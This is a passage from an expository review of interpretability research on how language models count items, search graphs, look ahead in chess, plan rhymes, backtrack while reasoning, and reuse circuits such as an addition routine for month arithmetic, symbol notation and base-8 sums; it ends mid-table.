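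They then moved activity from one record in the written list to the record before it. If the models use that activity to track their progress, they should skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. The lists had no written numbers, so the models couldn't have read their position from those. But the activity also identifies a particular city, and the models may have looked for whichever record follows that city in the passage. The experiment therefore shows that the models use this activity to keep their place, but not that the activity works as a counter.

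The final answer comes from the written list. When Shan and colleagues erased the model's activity at the original records after the list was complete, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 97%, but it fell to 1% when they erased the activity at the written list.

Every lookup is another chance to make a mistake. If each one fails independently with probability γ, the chance of finding all N records is

(1 − γ)ᴺ

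If each lookup failed 1% of the time, accuracy for 20 records would be about 82%. Lookups are less reliable in longer passages, so accuracy with reasoning still falls when a long text contains many records.

### Making a count or reading an existing one

Written reasoning could help a model count either by reporting a count the model already has or by producing a new one. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. A model could update the difference between the two counts at every turn and answer from that.

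Direct answers were generally no better than an uninformed guess. They depended far too much on the last few letters, whereas each letter had nearly the same influence when the models reasoned first. While reasoning, the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, writing more when there were more letters. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models build a count when they reason but not when they answer directly.

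This goes against the idea that models generally miscount because they fail to read out a count they have, though it doesn't rule out that these models had a count and didn't use it. Practice didn't help the models answer directly either. Over ten games, with feedback after each on whether they had been right, their answers became worse and more confident.

### Why identical items remain difficult

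The models Ait Hou and colleagues tested could avoid their errors by listing the items before giving the number. Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B then counted 97 to 100% of lists correctly, at both odd and even lengths. But Dai and Fan found no median change in counting capacity when they compared 77 models with and without reasoning on strings of identical items, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Among their six open models, reasoning more than doubled one model's capacity and reduced another's by 40%.

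Dai and Fan's explanation is that identical items give a model nothing to mark its place in the list. A model that has written "apple, banana, cherry" can find cherry in the original list and continue from there, but after "a, a, a", nothing in the text shows which "a" comes next. Even when copying such a string, the two models they tested began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. On the task where objects swap places, each object has a name, and reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, typically 4.6 times as many.

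This would also explain why Hasani and colleagues' bars made written counting work on repeated words. The bars gave the model places to return to, and each part they marked off was short enough to count in a single pass.

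## Search inside one pass and in written reasoning

Search means exploring alternative paths to a goal and giving up those that lead nowhere. Following a single sequence of steps isn't search, even if the sequence is long. A model can count a list by going through it from beginning to end, but finding a way out of a maze is harder because the right turn depends on what lies beyond it.

Small networks trained only on search can learn to do it in a single pass, and a network that plays chess does something similar. There is hardly any evidence that general language models search in a single pass, but many now try an approach, drop it and try another in their written reasoning. Researchers can check whether the parts involved existed before the models learned to reason this way.

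### Merging paths in a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to search directed graphs, sets of nodes joined by one-way links. The prompt lists the links in random order and names a start and a goal, and the model must name the next node on a path to the goal. Simple proofs have the same form. If all mammals are warm-blooded and all warm-blooded animals can shiver, proving that Alice the mammal can shiver means finding a path from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver."

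Suppose a graph has eight nodes, with two routes leading away from the start S:

S → A → B → C → G

S → P → Q → R

If the goal is G, the model should answer A. The links from S to A and from S to P don't show this by themselves, so the model has to find out where each one leads.

The trained networks work on every node at once, whereas a person might follow one route at a time. For each node, the network keeps a record of the nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention heads extend this record by adding the record of a node already in it. The table shows how the records would grow if every layer extended them as far as possible.

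| After layer | Record for S | Record for A | Record for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, P | B | Q |
| 2 | A, B, P, Q | B, C | Q, R |
| 3 | All the other nodes | B, C, G | Q, R |

In layer 2, S already leads to A and A leads to B, so the network adds B to S's record. By layer 3, B's record contains both C and G, and the network adds both to S's record at once. The goal is now in A's record but not in P's, so the network can answer A.

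This method is called path merging. The records cover one step, then two, then four, doubling with each layer. At that rate, six layers could cover 32 steps, whereas a network that advanced one step per layer would cover only six.

To find this method, Saparov and colleagues took 2,000 graphs and, for each one, changed attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and worked out which nodes each weight depended on. Path merging accounted for almost all of the trained networks' answers, and the same analysis didn't find it in an untrained network. The networks often merged smaller records than they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed.

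### What the networks needed to learn it

The choice of training graphs mattered a great deal. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 883 million graphs with up to 41 nodes. In graphs with randomly placed links, the network seldom has to look more than one or two steps ahead, and cases that require looking further are exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs did badly when it had to look five steps ahead, even though its training included some such cases.

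Another network was trained on graphs that required every search distance equally often and offered no useful shortcuts. It was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph tested. When the training graphs required at most 12 steps, the network could also search 13 and 14 steps, but no further.

Results were similar when the links were English sentences about made-up creatures, so the difficulty isn't limited to symbols. Ordinary text is probably more like the random graphs than the balanced ones, since few passages need a long search and many contain clues that make one unnecessary. If so, models wouldn't learn path merging well from ordinary text.

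Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks 14 times for each graph size, from different random starts. As the graphs grew, fewer runs mastered the task, until almost none did. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but were no quicker to find a full one.

Saparov and colleagues also let networks write out the intermediate steps of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it ends, then goes back to the last node with an untried link. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but the task still became harder to learn as graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. Splitting each step into choosing a visited node and then choosing one of its unvisited neighbours didn't solve the problem either.

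These networks were tiny and had no other training. The experiments show how hard it is to learn search from examples alone, but not what a model with billions of parameters can do. Saparov and colleagues suggest that much larger networks, or training that starts with easy graphs, might succeed.

### A proof about depth

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved several results about how many layers a transformer needs for depth-first search. Their transformers write down each node they visit and choose the next one in a single pass. Ma and Sojoudi wrote the proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them.

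One layer can't do this efficiently, because on a densely linked graph with N nodes it would have to send an amount of information proportional to N² to the position where the model answers. With two layers, an amount proportional to N log N is enough.

In the two-layer design, the first layer copies each node in the text onto the one after it, so the node at the end of each link also stores the node where the link starts. The second layer has two heads. One gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and the other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and backtracks otherwise.

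More layers let the model check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. This gives 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. As in path merging, the range roughly doubles with each layer. A longer range doesn't guarantee an efficient search, because the model only learns that a neighbour leads to the goal, not which neighbour is closest.

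Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer design. The training examples all used the same graph shape with shuffled node names, yet the resulting network could search any graph with the same number of nodes. They tested this on 64,325 steps from searches of random 16-node graphs, and the network eventually chose a valid move every time.

This doesn't contradict the earlier failures. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second in advance, and trained only the weights that determine where the second layer's heads attend. They didn't prove that training produces the deeper designs. They showed that transformers of modest depth can look far ahead, but ordinary training often fails to find such a solution, as Saparov and colleagues' experiments show.

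### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search procedure that tries out moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass, but plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It learned from the results of searches that an earlier version ran.

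Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook's move. If the network looks ahead, it should have some representation of the rook's move before it chooses the knight move.

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so Jenner and colleagues could test this square by square. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched activity from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would end reduced the probability of the right first move by an average amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square they had changed and the destination of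 the first move, no other square had even a third of this effect on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the destination square of the later move to the destination square of the first. Blocking this one connection, out of 4,096 in the head, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the destination of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

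This shows that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using puzzles that had an alternative line. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often chose the other. This suggests that it considers alternatives to some extent, but nobody has worked out how it compares them. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the seventh was faint.

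Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to find 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead parts seemed to work normally, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

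Leela, which has learned only chess, has the same kind of readout failure that Llama has with months. A model can therefore fail this way without reusing a routine from another task.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of writing rhymes is the closest thing to search that researchers have found inside a general language model. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

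When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. The intervention worked only at the line break. The planned word also affected words in the middle of the line, including the "like" before "rabbit". But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

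This is still weaker than search, even though the model has a goal and more than one candidate. In the eight-node graph, the choice between A and P depends on what comes several steps later. To choose "rabbit", the model only needs a word that rhymes with "grab it" and suits a line about a carrot, and the prompt already contains both facts. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the model works out a line ending in "habit", finds a problem and goes back to try "rabbit".

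Smaller open models plan even less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. The largest model did this over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which led it to write "an" instead of "a". When the researchers switched those features off, the model did worse on cases that needed "an".

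Rhymes were different, because the models could choose one in advance but mostly didn't prepare for it. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, the models retrieved the sound they needed from earlier in the text.

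Two other studies found differences between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports clear signs of rhyme planning at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. In *What's the plan?* (2026), intervening at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme was due.

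Hanna and Ameisen found that choosing "an" and completing a rhyme depend on different mechanisms, which suggests that models don't have one planning routine that they use across tasks. They suggest that models learn to plan for one common situation at a time. These look more like separate, dedicated mechanisms than a single borrowed one.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that take repeated internal steps before answering instead of writing out their reasoning. In 32% of cases on multiple-choice questions, these models settled on one answer and then switched to another. The answer they dropped was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, and they were more accurate when they switched. These models can thus revise an answer without writing, but ordinary language models don't take the extra internal steps. Switching between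 four given answers is also easier than finding a path without a list of options.

There is therefore very little evidence that language models search within a single pass using circuits built for other things. The graph networks and Leela learned to look ahead on tasks that directly rewarded it, and a language model can choose a rhyme without searching. Nobody seems to have moved a half-finished search from one task to another in a language model, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums.

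### A signal that existed before backtracking

Written reasoning lets a model record a failed attempt and start another. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, often write "Wait" and then try a different approach. Developers usually make them by training a base model further. If the base model is available, researchers can look inside it for parts that the reasoning model uses. This is one of the few cases in which they can check whether those parts existed before the further training.

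Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second model from the first by distillation (training one model to imitate another), using reasoning that a larger model had written.

The researchers had the reasoning model solve problems and used GPT-4o to mark where its solutions backtracked. They then gave the same text to the base model and recorded its activity 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the base model's average activity to get a direction in its residual stream, which they could add to either model as it wrote.

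| Direction found in | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean they were identical. Other changes to the reasoning model's activity, including directions taken from ordinary deductions, had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra backtracking. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so later parts of the reasoning model must have responded to it in some other way.

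The signal that can trigger backtracking was therefore already in the base model before further training taught the model to backtrack. The base model doesn't backtrack in response to the signal, so the further training must have created or connected the parts that do. Ward and colleagues don't know what the signal represents in the base model. It might be something like doubt about the preceding step, which would be useful for understanding many kinds of text.

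We should also expect some similarity between the models, because distillation starts from the base model's weights and can leave many of its directions in place. The more informative result is that this direction affects the new behaviour, though it explains only part of that behaviour. The signal was often active when the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues also measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm", which usually accompany backtracking but aren't the same thing.

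Later work supports the idea that internal signals influence backtracking but hasn't found the whole mechanism. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features in the same pair of models that affect both whether "wait" appears and how the reasoning continues, but it doesn't trace how these features influence one another. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering a different model, Olmo 3 32B, towards commitment to an answer made it less likely to backtrack.

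Researchers may also mistake the style of reasoning for reasoning itself. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that many supposed reasoning features may only track words and phrases common in reasoning text. The paper itself is about attention heads that emerge during later training, which would be new parts rather than borrowed ones.

### Learning when to use a routine

Reusing an existing routine involves much more than reusing a signal. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning and mainly need to learn when to use them. Four of its nine reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever leads to good ones. Another four were trained by distillation, and one by imitation followed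 by reinforcement learning.

For each pair of base and reasoning models, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they looked for a direction that would make the base model continue as the reasoning model would.

They then ran both models together, with the base model generating the text. Where the two would have produced different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add to the base model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

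| Base model | Later training | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
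| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the other five. The three rows for Qwen2.5-32B give the most useful comparison because those reasoning models share a base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use routines it already has, whereas distillation adds new routines or changes existing ones.

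In the last row, which covers the same pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, steering recovered almost nothing. This is compatible with their finding that Llama-3.1-8B has a signal that can trigger backtracking in the reasoning model. Llama-3.1-8B seems to lack much of what it would need to reason in the same way, or it may have the necessary routines and Venhoff and colleagues' method failed to find directions for them.

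The successful cases depend on choosing the right kind of step and the right steering directions, not only on encouraging the model to reason. Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning. In two of those pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

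But the base model relied heavily on the reasoning model, which determined when to intervene and what kind of step to encourage. The researchers had also fitted the steering directions to the reasoning model's output. Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability limited its performance, such as how it responded to the prompt.

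The scores also combine every kind of reasoning step, so a base model could improve by checking its arithmetic or setting out a problem clearly, without exploring alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some routines for written reasoning existed before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that search was one of them.

### More backtracking is not always better search

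*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Wrong attempts contained more backtracking and were more likely to have late bursts of it. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of models and problems. Some of this is expected, because a model has more reason to change course on a problem it can't solve. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models correct themselves more than other models do, but that other behaviours are more strongly linked to right answers.

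These results fit the view that timing is an important part of what models learn. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a model that backtracked about as much overall after reinforcement learning as before, but more on the problems it solved and less on those it got wrong. Training it to imitate worked solutions instead reduced backtracking on both. Because the starting point was already a reasoning model, the comparison shows how training changed its use of backtracking, but not where the ability came from. Finding the origin would require saved copies from before the model first learned to backtrack, and a test of whether the parts involved were already used to explore alternatives in some other task.

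## Whether reused circuits fail differently from dedicated ones

To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B has to turn August into 8 and later turn 14 into February. A circuit dedicated to months could skip both steps. Reused circuits may therefore introduce errors in the steps that connect them to a new task. But they may also make a model more reliable, because examples from several tasks help to train them.

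To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare a reused circuit with a dedicated one under the same conditions. The closest experiments don't fully make this comparison, but they suggest that reuse helps with unfamiliar inputs as long as the shared circuit receives them in its usual form.

### Four places where an error can arise

A model that reuses a circuit can fail to convert the input into the form the circuit takes, use the circuit outside the range in which it works, or fail to convert the result back. The circuit can also produce the right result, only for another process to override it.

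| Where the error seems to arise | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the input | Sums in Italian words | Median accuracy of 6.8% |
| Converting the input | Colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium | 93.7% right once researchers supplied the missing signal |
| Range of the routine | Long lists of identical items | Median limit of 50 items |
| Converting the result | Months after December | 55% right |
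| Override by another process | Short lists of common words | Probes find the right count in at least 85% of wrong answers |

The evidence is best for the months, because Feucht and colleagues moved the model's activity into written sums and often got the correct total. The locations of the other failures are less certain. De Varda and colleagues found a link between wrong answers and a barely active digit circuit, which suggests that the errors start at the input. But some sums that did engage the circuit also came out wrong, so some errors must arise later.

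When a model miscounts a short list, it is hard to tell whether its late layers overrode a correct answer or it failed to convert its count into an answer. Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-32B lists of eleven items and supplied the first digit of the answer. For the second digit, the model gave 2 a probability of 88.5% and the correct digit, 1, a probability of 11.1%. The logit lens showed the correct digit gaining probability in the middle layers before the late layers favoured the wrong one. But as with letter counts, the late layers may have supplied a default rather than replaced a usable answer. It is also unclear whether the model counts lists by reusing a routine from another task.

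Some errors fit none of the four places because the model uses a routine where it doesn't apply. GPT-2 small made this kind of error when it used its circuit for predicting later years to fill in the year a war had started, where the answer should have been an earlier year.

### What a dedicated mechanism would share

Dedicated mechanisms also have a limited range. The networks that learned path merging could search only slightly further than they had in training. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a similar limit in an earlier one-layer network that had learned only to add five-digit numbers. It got about 99% of sums right but failed on sums like 77778 + 22222, where a 1 has to carry through four digits. Such sums are rare, so a test on random numbers would hardly reveal the fault.

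Overrides don't require reuse either, as Leela's mistakes in chess puzzles show. That leaves the conversions as a possible source of extra errors. A dedicated month circuit would still have to recognise "August" and produce "February", but it wouldn't have to convert months to numbers and back. If reuse causes extra errors, most should arise in these conversions, while the routine itself works normally. Llama's errors after December fit this pattern.

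Reuse should also make errors on different tasks occur together. When Feucht and colleagues switched off Llama's addition neurons, the model got worse at sums and at calculations with months, weekdays and hours. If each task had its own circuit, damage to one could have left the other three intact.

### What a fair test requires

Feucht and colleagues had no version of Llama with a dedicated month circuit to compare against, so Llama's errors don't show that reusing a circuit made it worse at month arithmetic. The small network that adds modulo 113 is a poor substitute for that comparison because it learned only one task, from very different data.

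A fair test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same data and tested on the same task, that differ only in where the circuit for that task came from. To test arithmetic with calendar months, for example, researchers could train both models on the same sums and calendar questions. Whenever one model saw a calendar question, they would block the neurons it had formed for sums, so that it had to form a separate circuit. In the other, they would block an equal number of unrelated neurons, because losing neurons might itself reduce accuracy.

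The researchers would then have to check that the circuits turned out as intended, for example by moving totals between sums and months. The models should also be about equally accurate on familiar questions, or the comparison might only show which one had learned the task better. After that, the researchers could test longer offsets and new wordings to see whether the two kinds of circuit fail differently. They would need several training runs of each kind, since small networks can reach different solutions from different random starts.

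### An addition circuit that learned to subtract

Quirke and colleagues controlled the origin of a circuit directly by training small networks to add, then worked out how the networks did it. The networks classify each pair of digits by whether it always produces a carry, never does, or does so only if a carry arrives from the right. They then combine these results to pass carries along. These networks made at most one error in a million sums.

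The researchers copied the weights of such a network into a larger, untrained one. They trained the combined network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, then switched off its nodes one at a time to see which it needed. A node here is one attention head or MLP layer at one token position. The table shows how many of the 48 inserted nodes one combined network used.

| Task | Inserted nodes in use | Share |
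|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 88% |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 | 83% |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 | 60% |

Many inserted nodes now performed additional calculations. A node that originally added two digits now also subtracted them, in either order. Quirke and colleagues suggest that such a node supplies all the possible results, and that later parts of the model use the operator and the sign of the answer to select one.

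Accuracy was lower when the researchers restored the inserted parts' original weights every 100 training steps to preserve them. So the network did better when it could adapt the addition circuit than when it had to build around a fixed one. The way the network did addition also changed, and came to use 19 nodes outside the inserted set.

This is strong evidence of reuse, because the addition circuit existed before the network saw any subtraction. But the counts don't show whether reuse made subtraction more reliable. All seven combined networks made at most about one error in 100,000 questions, which leaves little room for a difference in accuracy. Reuse might have helped the networks learn faster or handle rare cases, such as subtractions that borrow across many digits. To measure any such benefit, researchers would need to compare them with networks of the same size that learned both tasks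 from a random start.

### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) examined how a shared circuit handles unfamiliar inputs. They trained a two-layer network to add modulo 59, giving it each number either directly or through a variable. For example, the prompt might set b to 17 and then ask for b + 19, which is 36.

The training data excluded about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. Certain variables also never appeared first in a sum, and certain others never appeared second. The trained network got 99.4% of the sums with missing pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions.

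The network first looks up the values of the variables. In the first layer, each number in an assignment picks up information about the variable before it. In the second layer, attention uses this information to find the numbers to add and brings them to the end of the prompt. The MLP block there then adds them. Its input was almost the same for a sum with variables as for the equivalent sum with plain numbers.

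The conversion is therefore good enough that the adder works regardless of how the numbers arrived. This may be the main difference from sums written in Italian words, where the digit circuit often barely responds. The network also learned to add plain numbers before it learned to use variables, so the lookup developed around an adder that already worked.

Part of this success doesn't depend on reuse, since the network that adds in a cycle of 113 also handles pairs it has never seen, and it takes only one form of input. With sharing, Exoo and colleagues' network didn't need a second general method for adding variables. They had also left out the first layer's MLP block, so the network had only one MLP block in which to add. A large model has many, so it could more easily form separate adders for different kinds of input.

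The network also needed enough varied examples. It didn't handle all plain sums until its training included at least about a quarter of the possible pairs. Sums with two variables had to be at least about a fifth as common in training as sums with no variables.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) traces how a network trained on short programs learns to look up variables when one refers to another, which *Assign and Add* doesn't show. The network first guessed, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments and failed whenever the right one came later. It learned only after that to follow the chain from one variable to the next, a method that can work with any value.

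### Facts stored once or twice

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of combining facts. In composition tasks, the network chains facts together. For example, it infers that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. In comparison tasks, the network looks up the same property of two things, such as the ages of two people, and outputs which is greater.

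The researchers trained eight-layer networks on made-up facts. The training data included every fact individually, but left some facts out of all the examples that combined two. After long training, the networks could use those facts in comparisons, but they never learned to use them in compositions, even after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues traced this difference to where the networks store facts. In comparison tasks, the lower layers look up both values in parallel and the upper layers compare them, so each fact needs to be stored in only one place. In composition tasks, the lower layers find Michelle and the upper layers then look up her birth year, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. They learn this copy only if the fact comes second in some training example.

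This suggests that a shared store helps, but comparison and composition differ in more than how they store facts. A more controlled test keeps the task the same and makes the layers share weights, so that the second lookup can use the same store as the first. Wang and colleagues report that a version of this design improved composition with the unfamiliar facts. The test is close to fair, although sharing weights also reduces the number of separate parameters.

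He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a limit to this benefit in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They trained networks with shared weights until the networks could combine facts that had appeared only individually, then taught them 2,000 new facts. The networks could use a new fact in the first lookup almost immediately. When they needed a new fact in the second lookup, they found the right intermediate answer but failed to complete the chain. So even when both lookups use the same weights, a network may be able to use a fact in only one of them.

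He and colleagues also trained a network with extra examples that placed the rarely combined facts second. This network did about as well on the original test, but the intermediate answer didn't reliably appear in its middle layers. It memorised the new facts without learning to combine them with old ones. Networks with similar scores on familiar facts can therefore perform differently on new ones. But the networks had different training examples, and neither reused a circuit from another task, so this isn't a direct test of reuse.

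### Borrowing a shift

The same reused parts can help a model with one unfamiliar task and fail on another. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums with answers that were each 1 too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. All six models could learn to answer 7, and they did better with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples, although ordinary text probably contains very few sums like these.

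Gemma-2 9B seems to compute the ordinary answer first and then shift it. At each wrong answer in the examples, some attention heads record how it differs from the model's prediction. At the end of the prompt, six other heads retrieve this information and each add part of the shift. For an ordinary answer of 6, one head might make 7 more likely while another makes 5 less likely.

With 16 examples, the model got 86% of these altered sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the output of the six heads with their output on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time, so the first step, adding, still worked without the second. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

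The same six heads also helped when the answers were 2 too high, when a letter had to move two places in the alphabet, and when the correct option in a multiple-choice question had to move from A to B. Some accuracy remained on the letter and multiple-choice tasks without the heads, so other parts of the model must contribute too. Ye and colleagues studied finished models, so we don't know what the heads originally formed to do.

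Sums in base 8 were much harder. Base 8 has only the digits 0 to 7, so eight is written as 10. A two-digit answer is the same as the decimal answer when the last digits add up to 7 or less, and 2 higher otherwise. The model has to add 2 to some answers and leave others unchanged. The table shows how often it did this correctly after 32 examples.

| Last digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Decimal answer | Right adjustment |
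|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14% |

Without the six heads, the model never adjusted an answer, so its few successful adjustments depended on them. Most errors came from leaving the decimal answer unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a simple shift from examples but not when to use it. A model with a circuit for base 8 might avoid these errors, but without the borrowed shift, this model would have failed every sum that needs an adjustment.

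### Sums in letters

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as u for 0 and c for 9, and asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to add the resulting numbers.

| Model | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07% | 5.97% |
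| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.58% | 2.51% |

Yan and colleagues found that models couldn't transfer their skill at addition to a new notation, and they conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying the rules of addition. But a model with a working adder would also fail if it couldn't turn the symbols into numbers or the total back into symbols. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because Yan and colleagues didn't look inside the models. Copying the model's internal activity between a sum in digits and the same sum in symbols, in both directions, would help locate the error.

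Other results suggest that the addition itself was also unreliable. In 11,918 of 50,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B got a sum right in one order but usually got it wrong in the other. Swapping the numbers doesn't change the notation, so a failure to read new symbols can't explain these errors. They fit a collection of partial rules better than a single general method.

Models trained to reason in writing performed better with symbols. Another language model judged how well each model added the digits in each position. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 73.8% with digits to 0.8% with symbols, while a version of Llama-70B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68.9% to 42.9%. The smaller drop may be because written working lets a model translate each symbol before adding, but the extra training could also have improved other steps.

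Training on one notation didn't carry over to the other. Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B got 83.0% of sums right in digits and 0.6% in symbols. Training on worked answers in digits raised accuracy on digits to 97.2% and lowered it on symbols to 0%. The same kind of training on symbols gave 30.7% on symbols and 0% on digits. The model may have started to answer every sum in symbols, which would explain the drop on digits without any damage to a shared adder. Training on symbols with a different method, which compared right answers with wrong ones, gave 24.1% on symbols and 50.7% on digits, so learning the new notation doesn't have to destroy the old skill completely.

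### Whether reuse helps or hurts

Reusing a circuit lets a model learn a general rule once and apply it to any input it can convert into the right form. But each conversion is another step that can fail, and the model may use a familiar routine where it doesn't apply. The same model can have both the benefit and these errors, since the benefit comes from the shared circuit and the errors come from how the model converts inputs for it or selects it.

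The evidence supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

| Conclusion | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts can serve several tasks | Demonstrated | Interventions in Llama, Gemma and small networks |
| A model can reach the right total and still give a wrong answer | Demonstrated for months in one model | Feucht and colleagues moved the total into a written sum |
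| Sharing weights between layers can help a network combine facts in new ways | Demonstrated in small networks | Wang and colleagues kept the task the same |
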